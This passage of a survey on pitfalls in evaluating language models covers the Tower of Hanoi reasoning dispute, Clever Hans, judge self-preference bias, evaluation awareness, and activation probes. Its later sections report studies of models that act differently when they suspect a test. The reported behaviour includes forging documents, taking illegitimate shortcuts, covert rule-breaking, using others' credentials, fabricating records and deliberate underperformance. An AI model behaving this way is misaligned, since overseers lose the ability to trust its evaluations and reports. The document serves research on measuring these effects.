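Beger and colleagues likewise contrast performance with competence, the cognitive science term for underlying ability. They cite Chaz Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), among other papers. Their results show that evaluations can err in either direction. Tests that used pictures missed some competence the models had, while tests that used digits credited them with competence they lacked.

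An easier version of a test may also leave out something that matters. For example, a company that wants a model to process scanned invoices needs it to read images.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) argues that reasoning models fail completely once problems become complex enough. The best known of its four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, and the solver must move it to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The solver has to move all the other disks out of the way before moving the largest, then move them back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves required and adds one, so n disks require 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

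The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They had to list every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer count as wrong. Accuracy was high for small stacks, began to drop sharply at seven or eight disks and then fell to near zero. Around that point the models also started to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they had plenty left. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving skills.

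Critics suspected that the answers were too long for the output limit. Claude and DeepSeek could each produce up to 64,000 tokens, including their reasoning. A move such as "[1, 0, 2]", which takes disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2, is about 10 tokens in OpenAI's tokenizer.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of the 64,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
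| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

With 13 or more disks, a model could not have given a correct answer in this form. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the token limit can't explain the collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves takes up only 4% of the limit. Other tokenizers will give different counts, since *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that a single long word takes anywhere from four to nine tokens. But even at 20 tokens a move, the list for eight disks would take up only 8% of the limit.

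The figure of 10 tokens per move comes from the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). The AI model Claude Opus wrote most of it. The first version assumed that models had to write out the whole list of moves again at every step. The total number of tokens then grows with the square of the number of moves, to roughly 5 × (2ⁿ)², and passes 64,000 at about seven disks. This matched the collapse almost exactly, but commenters pointed out that the models do not write their answers that way. The first version also gave the figure as 5 tokens per move, although its formula used 10.

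The corrected reply puts the ceiling at 12 or 13 disks, although by its own figures 13 do not fit. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before this ceiling and now argues that models choose to stop early. As evidence, the reply quotes a model's statement that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". An evaluator who marks such an answer as a failure to reason has misread it.

If a model only stopped early, its list of moves should be correct up to that point. Instead, Shojaee and colleagues found illegal moves, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks. Later work also indicates that length was not the main problem. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the puzzle with up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut off. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small Qwen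 model solving the seven-disk puzzle moved correctly until move 23, when it put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued to move 63, which would be the right number of moves for six disks, and then reported the puzzle as finished.

Lawsen was right about another puzzle, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, reports that the puzzle can be solved for any number of pairs if the boat holds at least four people, but for at most five pairs if it holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had used a three-seat boat for six or more pairs, so they had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles.

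They now include only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They point out that the models were already failing with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. The models' first mistake came as early as move 4. Neither the impossible puzzles nor the output limit explains that failure.

Lawsen asked several models to write a Lua function that would print the solution to the 15-disk puzzle, which needs 32,767 moves, instead of listing the moves themselves. Lawsen reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but ran too few trials for firm statistics. Of the four models Lawsen names, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested in the original experiment.

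The result shows that a model can state a method for a puzzle whose moves it could not list. It doesn't show that the model worked out the method, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the solution probably appears many times in its training data. It also doesn't show that the model can carry out the method step by step. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by supplying the algorithm, and performance still collapsed at about the same point.

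They repeated the test with another puzzle, Checker Jumping, to show that the result was not peculiar to the Tower of Hanoi. But the algorithm they supplied for this puzzle tries moves and backtracks when a move fails, so the model still had to search for a solution. The second test is therefore weaker evidence that models cannot follow prescribed steps.

A model that is equally reliable at every move can still show a sudden collapse as disks are added, so the collapse need not mean that reasoning stops at some level of complexity. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of producing a perfect list is 0.99 raised to the number of moves. That is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and 0.6% for nine.

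*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this kind of explanation. It asked for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with randomly labelled disks, so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the pattern fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. Shojaee and colleagues object that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at temperature zero. That rules out random token choice as the main cause, but the network can also make errors in its calculations, which remain at temperature zero.

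A constant error rate does not explain all the results. If the rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same point in any long puzzle, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with ten. A constant rate also doesn't explain why the models used fewer reasoning tokens on harder puzzles. The models may have abbreviated on purpose, as Lawsen thinks, or training may have left them poor at judging how much reasoning a long problem needs.

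*LEAD* (2026) describes an experiment that could separate some of these explanations. The model either writes the whole solution in one long context or receives only the current position and makes one move. In both conditions, the prompt contains the best strategy. If the model gets nearly all the individual moves right but still fails on the whole solution, the difficulty is keeping track of a long answer, which is also why memory management matters in tests of agents. If it often gets individual moves wrong despite having the strategy, a longer output limit will not help.

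## Effects of being observed and of the observer's expectations

Evaluators can also change a result without meaning to. The questioner may give away the answer, the subject may behave differently because it recognises the test, and the marker may see what they expect. Psychologists found all three problems in studies of animals and people long before anyone tested a language model. Each problem needs its own remedy. For example, hiding the answer from the questioner prevents leaks but doesn't stop the subject from recognising the test.

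### Clever Hans and the leaked answer

In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to read, count and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. A panel of 13 experts found no trickery, according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then compared tests in which the questioner knew the answer with tests in which nobody present did. Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, gives these results:

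| Task | Correct when nobody knew the answer | Correct when the questioner knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Adding two numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Finding a written word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |

For the sums, Pfungst and the horse's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, each whispered one number into Hans's ear, so only the horse could have known the total. When they repeated each sum knowing the total, Hans nearly always got it right.

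Pfungst next tried to find out which sense Hans was using. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in two (6%) of the 35 tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner. When he could see the questioner, 89% of his answers were correct. Horse Journals wrongly gives the 6% as the result when von Osten did not know the answer.

Earlier tests with smaller blinders had misled people. Hans was right in 24% of the 25 tests in which he clearly could not see the questioner, and in 72% of the 39 tests in which it was doubtful whether he could. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as ones in which Hans could not see, so Hans appeared to answer about 53% correctly without seeing the questioner.

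Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten involuntarily bent forward a little, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten jerked his head slightly upwards, and Hans stopped. The horse's unusual skill was reading these small movements, not doing arithmetic.

Von Osten, Hans's owner, believed that Hans could hear him silently thinking the question. In his own tests, Hans failed 19 times out of 20 when von Osten thought the sound was blocked, and succeeded all 28 times when he thought it was not. Pfungst repeated the tests and sometimes got correct answers with the sound supposedly blocked. He attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion, meaning that von Osten's expectations affected his own movements and so produced evidence for a false theory.

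AI tests can also contain unintended cues that affect the answers. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a conversation transcript came from a test or from ordinary use. In one experiment, every transcript came from ordinary use, so the ratings should not have depended on who wrote the replies. On a scale from 0 (ordinary use) to 1 (test), transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.41, those by a GPT model 0.53 and those by a Gemini model 0.60. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variance in the ratings.

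If a benchmark took its real conversations mostly from Claude and its tests mostly from other models, a model could score well by recognising a writing style. Li and colleagues replaced the ends of conversations with text written by the model under test, but the effect remained. They recommend taking the real conversations from the same model family as the model under test.

Russell's window-frame test can reveal leaks in multiple-choice tests. The evaluator removes the question and checks whether the model still picks the right option more often than chance.

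### Judges that expect a good answer

In 1963, the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave students ordinary laboratory rats to train in a maze. They told some students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and others that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. The rats described as good at mazes did better. A student who expects success may handle a rat differently or record its runs more generously, and the scores alone do not show which happened.

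Language models that grade other models' replies may also be biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference bias as a model's tendency to favour its own responses when it acts as a judge. This would distort any benchmark in which the grader is also being tested.

A judge that usually votes for its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. To separate these explanations, researchers look at cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than the competing answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even in these cases the judge may vote for its own answer by chance rather than from bias, because a judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right.

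Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and keeps the rival the same. If a judge votes for its own wrong answers 50% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 45% of the time, only the 5-point difference can come from the answer being its own.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies, including *Beyond the Surface*. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The results varied a great deal between judges, as these examples show:

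| Judge | Task | Average probability of voting for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 30.6% | −5.1 points | 144 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Following instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points | 324 |
| GPT-4 | Summarising news | 49.2% | −17.8 points | 59 |

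GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for those of other models. Gemma's preference for its own answers fell by about half.

According to the lay summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* on ICML's website, most reported self-preference is an artefact of experimental design, and the signature of true self-preference is absent from 89.6% of reported instances. The second claim overstates the result, because the 89.6% is a share of the total measured preference, and about half of the individual results remained statistically significant.

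The judges were mostly older models, such as Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-3.5, and some of the results rest on a few dozen questions. On open-ended tasks, other language models decided which answer was worse. The control could also hide a preference for related models, because if the substitute answer comes from the judge's own family, a bias towards that family's style raises both votes and cancels out. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave similarly to them.

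*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) comes closer to the experiment with the rats, because it changes only what the judge is led to expect. Ten models judged combinations of story requirements drawn from a prepared list, so none had written the material. They gave identical content higher marks when a label named them as the author and lower marks when it named another model. An evaluator can prevent this by removing the names. That doesn't hide a recognisable style, but Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that authorship matters much less than earlier studies implied.

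### How well models recognise a test

People may behave differently when they know someone is observing them, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. A language model can react this way only if something in its input reveals the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether it states this or represents it internally.

One way to measure whether a model can recognize tests is to show it many transcripts and ask which are tests. *EvalDetectBench* credits Needham and colleagues (2025) with the first systematic measurement, which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best of Needham and colleagues' nine models reached 0.83 overall, and the highest figure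 for agent transcripts was 0.95.

Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research also found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

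Asking a model about tests may make it more suspicious. If the question raises every transcript's score equally, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But if it raises suspicion mainly about ambiguous real conversations, the AUROC will be too low.

The wording of the question also affects whether a model classifies a transcript as a test. GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of the transcripts from two work-related benchmarks as tests when asked about the motivation behind the conversation, but more than 89% when asked about the transcripts' origin. It could apparently recognise a benchmark and still describe the task's purpose as practical. Li and colleagues therefore chose up to five questions separately for each model. In their validation, using one fixed set for every model lowered the AUROC by as much as 0.08.

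Li and colleagues treat a model's answers to direct questions as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, assuming that it answers honestly. Counting how often a model mentions a test unprompted gives a lower limit, because it may recognise one without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and collected three replies to each. At least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign of evaluation awareness, though the grader was told to choose the lower category when in doubt, so it probably missed some hints. Signals inside the models barely predicted which replies would mention a test.

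Commercial models can mention being tested far more often than open models do. *EvalDetectBench* cites Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such mentions rose from 20% to 80% during training. These rates depend on the test as well as the model, so they do not show that commercial models are ten times more aware of being tested than open ones.

### What models do differently

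A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would outside one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that detecting a test and changing behaviour in response can diverge substantially. An experiment on behaviour therefore has to compare what the model does with and without signs of a test.

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, wrote 150 harmful requests in two versions. One asked for something like a forged academic transcript from a real university, and the other named an obviously invented one, such as "Test University". They counted how often three open models used a document-writing tool to comply. They then repeated the experiment after editing the models' weights to strengthen or weaken an internal pattern linked to remarks about being tested. These are the percentages of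 requests that each model carried out:

| Model | Invented university | Real university | Real, awareness strengthened | Real, awareness weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 69.7 | 36.2 | 56.3 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.5 | 20.1 | 22.2 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 20.8 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 9.4 |

The difference between the first two columns is weak evidence that the model suspected a test. Forging a document from a university that doesn't exist harms almost nobody, so a model could reasonably comply more often for that reason alone.

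Editing the weights to change a model's awareness of being tested addresses this problem because the request stays the same. Strengthening that awareness made QwQ and the DeepSeek model more willing to forge documents, perhaps because a test has no real victims. Weakening it doubled Qwen3's compliance, which may mean that Qwen3 had complied less when it suspected a test. The edits can also disturb a model in other ways, so the size of these changes is uncertain. If their directions are right, evaluation awareness raises compliance in some models and lowers it in others.

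Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas where following a rule meant setting aside a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that their answers might be monitored, by about 5 to 50 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

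The researchers worded the rule differently for each value, so they could not fully separate the effects of the values from those of the wording. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة*, the order of the options also affected some of the gaps. The experiment tested only how models react to a statement about monitoring, not whether they would notice monitoring for themselves.

The best comparison with real use is an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published in November 2026 and reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They compared six models' results on a safety test called "Respect warnings" with their behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models did worse in the test by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although many people worry that models behave better in tests than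 in use.

In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. But their beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly inferred that they should heed warnings. They succeeded in only 22.8% when they inferred that the test was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. In that case, a model could mistake a genuine warning for an attack and reasonably ignore it.

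This is still a correlation, and the cases where models guessed the wrong purpose may have been more confusing to begin with. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that their test cases and real cases match only approximately, so the test may have been harder.

Evaluation awareness can also make safety training look more effective than it is. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Special training reduced covert rule-breaking by models such as o3 and o4-mini from about 13% to 0.4%. The researchers also showed that recognising a test made the models break rules less often. Some of the improvement may disappear outside tests, but these figures do not show how much.

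The latest results suggest that the effect differs even between successive versions of a model. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a test environment that tempts models to take an illegitimate shortcut. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced the shortcut rate from 34% to 7% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. peralice calls these results very tentative. They come from one environment, and a line about measuring behaviour may also work as a hint to behave well.

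Anthropic's own figures for a related model, Mythos 5.2, are hard to interpret. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the model's system card (the safety report published with it) reports that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of automated audits, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. These figures come from measurements inside the models. As cheema points out, the card gives little or no indication of whether awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much, so readers don't know in which direction to adjust the safety results.

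Heidari and colleagues cite a case in Anthropic's 2026 documentation in which an external evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. According to Infobae, OpenAI monitors models during training and ordinary use, and runs agents that search for failures. Those agents found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records without telling the user.

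### Good conduct and capability

These experiments on behaviour all measured conduct, such as whether a model refused a harmful request or took a shortcut. None measured whether a model solves more mathematics problems when it recognises a test. Models can also recognise capability benchmarks. When asked whether transcripts were authentic, Claude Opus 4.6 classified 95% to 100% of those from a multilingual knowledge test and a hacking test as evaluations. But a mathematics problem has the same answer in a test as in ordinary use, so recognising the test gives the model less reason to change its reply.

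A model's behavior can affect its capability score. If a model refuses to write attack code because it suspects a test, an evaluator may conclude that it cannot write the code. If it takes a shortcut that the marking program accepts, it earns marks for a problem it did not solve. An instruction not to take shortcuts would then lower its score but make the score more accurate. A model could also look less capable than it is by deliberately underperforming.

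To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's capability score, an evaluator could give the model the same problems with three prompts: the original, the original plus a line saying that the problems are a benchmark, and the original plus an irrelevant line of similar length. If both added lines changed the score by the same amount, the experiment would give no evidence that recognising the test mattered.

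## Measurements taken inside the model

Researchers can also look for evidence inside a model, where output limits and parsers don't affect the measurement. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. If the activations differ systematically between tests and ordinary requests, the model holds information about the difference, even if its output never mentions it. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used activations to study evaluation awareness without asking direct questions, which can signal to a model that it is being tested.

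Any score calculated from a model's activations also depends on the evaluator's choices. The evaluator has to write the example prompts that define what a test looks like, choose which layer and tokens to read, and pick the texts on which to check the result.

### From activations to a score

A probe is a simple calculation that reads one piece of information from activations. A trained probe often has this form:

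P(test) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here a is the list of activations, w is an equally long list of weights, and b is a constant. The expression w·a is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Training adjusts w and b so that the probe labels a set of examples as accurately as possible.

Much of the research on evaluation awareness uses a method that needs no such training. The researcher averages the activations over prompts that look like tests, does the same for prompts that look like ordinary use, and subtracts:

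d = mean(a | test prompts) − mean(a | ordinary prompts)

Researchers call the result, d, a direction. A new text's score is d·a, and the AUROC measures how well these scores separate tests from ordinary requests.

Suppose the activations consist of two numbers. The first is 1 in a test and 0 otherwise, and the second is 3 in a multiple-choice question and 0 otherwise. If, among the prompts used to build the direction d, every test prompt is multiple-choice and no ordinary prompt is, then d = (1, 3). A new ordinary multiple-choice question has activations (0, 3) and scores 1×0 + 3×3 = 9, while a test without multiple-choice options has activations (1, 0) and scores 1. The direction mostly detects multiple choice, although its builder meant it to detect tests.

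In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) found this confusion in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained to tell benchmark questions from chat messages correctly classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions. After DeepSeek-V3 rewrote ordinary chat messages in benchmark format, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. It flagged none of the items in a set of conversational test material.

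Training on all four combinations of purpose and format reduced the 94.5% to 7.2%, and the new probe recognised all the conversational test items. Devbunova concludes that the probe learned the underlying concept. It may instead have learned to recognise the sources, since the conversational test items were all opening lines from one dialogue dataset, and DeepSeek wrote all the reformatted messages.

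### When the probe does the work

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argued that a powerful probe might learn a task itself, leading researchers to conclude wrongly that it had found the answer in the model. Earlier researchers had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

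*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe that identifies parts of speech might just memorise that "walk" is a verb. To check for this, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, relabels the text to match and trains the same kind of probe again. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so it could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

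The control assumes that only the probe can account for success on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this after testing a method that reached 74.48% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the paper, but other tests there suggested the opposite. If activations identify each word clearly, a probe can more easily learn a random label for each word, so high accuracy on random labels doesn't prove that the accuracy came from the probe alone.

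Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will help the model when inserted into its attempt to answer directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

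### Does evaluation awareness grow with model size?

Nguyen and colleagues built an activation direction for Llama-3.3-70B from multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model was aware that it was being evaluated. They paired each question with both answers and subtracted the activations at "no" from those at "yes". They then tested how well the direction separated test prompts from ordinary-use prompts, using 200 of each from the Situational Awareness Dataset. The AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters.

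The comparison is somewhat biased towards the real direction, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of 80 layers using the same 400 prompts and tested the random directions only at that layer. They studied a single model and made no claim about how awareness changes with size.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. They scored each model by how far the probe's AUROC was from 0.5 at the model's best layer. This treats an AUROC of 0.3 like one of 0.7, so a direction that consistently ranks ordinary prompts above tests counts as a success. The scores rose with model size, which the researchers said would let people forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. That claim goes well beyond the evidence, because the scores measure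 only how easily a probe separates two sets of prompts.

They also found that the chat template, the standard text marking where each speaker's turn begins, substantially changed the score of one model, GPT-OSS-20B. They left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because the scores of those models did not rise with size, and suggested that the models might have seen test questions in training.

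*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more sizes within each family and got a different result. In Gemma 2, the AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose and fell without a steady trend. The highest score, 0.873, came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. When Manek asked that model directly which prompts were tests, 60% of its replies were usable, and 50.8% of those were correct, about what guessing would give.

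### Thirty-six ways to define a test

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, asked how much these scores depend on the wording used to build the direction. Noël wrote six passages telling the model it was being evaluated, for example in a benchmark or a safety trial, and six describing ordinary use, such as a private chat. Pairing each evaluation passage with each ordinary-use passage gave 36 pairs. Both passages in a pair surrounded the same task text, and Noël scored every direction on the 400 prompts that the earlier studies had used.

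The main analysis used four Qwen2.5 models. These are the scores for three pairs that share an evaluation passage about human supervisors watching a trial. As in the earlier studies of size, a score is how far the AUROC is from 0.5 at the best layer.

| Passage describing ordinary use | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
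| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Request from an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude that evaluation awareness grows with size if they used the first pair, but that it shrinks if they used the third. The correlations across all 36 pairs ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

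Correlations based on four models can easily arise by chance, so Noël repeatedly split the 400 prompts in half and compared the trends. The trends from the two halves correlated at 0.874 after correction for the smaller number of prompts. Each pair therefore gives a fairly stable trend for these four models, but splitting the prompts can't show whether the same trend would appear in four other models.

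The directions also changed with the wording. Two directions built from the same pair but different halves of the task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37.

Using generalizability theory, Noël attributes 0.8% of the variance in scores to the model. The coefficient for the usual design, with one prompt pair and one sample of items, is 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to 0.021, and unlimited prompt pairs to 0.541. Adding prompt pairs helps more because the interaction between models and prompt pairs has 13.4 times the variance of the interaction between models and items.

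A low coefficient might also mean that the four models hardly differ in evaluation awareness. Averaged over all 36 prompt pairs, their scores span only 0.023, while Manek's scores for the same models span 0.102. If the true differences were as large as Manek's, about nine pairs would be enough to reach the conventional coefficient of 0.8.

### Choices the papers don't mention

Published descriptions of the method also leave out details that affect the score. Noël wrote 12 versions of the software that were all consistent with a published description but differed in details such as which layers to consider, whether to ignore blank tokens and how to encode line breaks. When Noël included the software version as a facet, it accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. At one point in the project, changing only how line breaks were encoded reversed the sign of a main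 result.

Heidari and colleagues also found that the choice of token matters. In five of their six models, activations at the prompt's last token separated tests from ordinary use best in the middle or later layers. In Nemotron3-49B, they separated the two only in the first few layers and performed near chance in the rest.

Noël then tried to find out what score a direction would get if it contained no information about evaluation. Manek's released material pairs each question with two possible answers, one indicating a test and one ordinary use. For each pair, Noël randomly decided which answer to subtract from which:

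d(random) = average of ±(a₁ − a₂)

The questions, the averaging and the choice of the best layer stay the same, but the plus and minus signs are no longer related to tests. These meaningless directions scored between 70% and 116% of Manek's published scores. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the published score was 0.190, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt layout.

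A meaningless direction can do this well because the 400 scoring prompts differ in form. The test prompts are multiple-choice questions about the model's situation, and the ordinary ones are requests from users. A simple program that looked only at which words occurred separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Many directions respond slightly to such differences, and picking the best of dozens of layers raises the score. Unlike the directions, the program learned from the labels on the scoring prompts, so its 0.993 does not mean that it is the better detector.

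### What remains of the published claims

The rising trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported still holds after the one correction that Noël could make. Subtracting the advantage of choosing the best layer reduces the correlation with model size from 0.600 to 0.561. It is still unknown whether the trend would also hold after a test with meaningless directions, because that test would have required running all 15 models.

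Manek also claimed that the best layer moves from late in the network to early as models grow. Noël found that resampling the items typically moved the best layer across 26% of the network's depth, and in one case across 83%. Several layers score almost equally well, so which one ranks highest is largely due to chance. The data therefore can't establish Manek's claim, though it may be true.

If the Qwen models that Chaudhary and colleagues excluded had unusual scores because they had seen the questions in training, the pattern should appear whichever prompt pair the researcher uses. In Noël's data, the small Qwen models outscored the large ones under 18 of the 36 pairs, so the pattern alone is not evidence of contamination. Manek had tested for memorisation directly by having models complete the questions from their first 60%, and found little sign of it.

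Noël attributes the disagreement about size to the choice of prompts, because both published correlations fall within the range of the 36 pairs. Noël's experiment shows that wording can reverse a trend, but it doesn't establish that wording caused this disagreement. Both published studies appear to have built their directions from the same set of about 200 questions from Nguyen and colleagues. They tested different models and may have used different templates and software, any of which could have caused the disagreement.

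Noël also found that two of the released data files appear to have their rows and columns swapped. The sign of a published trend depends on which arrangement is right. Noël contacted both groups of researchers and reports no reply.

Noël worked alone and based the main analysis on four small models from one family, which is too few to estimate the variance between models precisely. The 36 pairs were also designed rather than sampled from what researchers write, and the prompt would have accounted for a smaller share of the variance if the wordings had been more similar. In two further families, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, the trend still changed sign between pairs, but the coefficient was 0.067 for Qwen3 and 0.263 for OLMo-2. For OLMo-2, scores rose with model size on 83% of the pairs. These results don't show whether models represent being tested, which Noël treats as a separate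 question.

### Interpreting an untrained network

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. These small networks learn to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few "features" chosen from many thousands. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a concept the model uses. To check, they have a language model describe a feature from examples, then test whether the description predicts where the feature is active.

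In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. For the largest model, the trained and random versions got overlapping scores, even though the random version had learned nothing. The scores differed more for the smallest models.

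The structure of language may explain this. A random network still turns each word into its own consistent pattern of numbers, so an autoencoder can find an easily described feature for a particular word. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random pattern, the scores fell to near chance.

They do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Features from later layers depended less on single words in trained networks than in random ones, a difference that the usual scores do not show. They also cite two earlier experiments that distinguished trained networks from random ones. One used a single-layer language model, and the other used models of chess, where useful concepts may not correspond to individual symbols as they do in language.

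Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder. These are their main scores, where 1 is the best possible:

| Measure | Autoencoder with random parts | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
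| Reading a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

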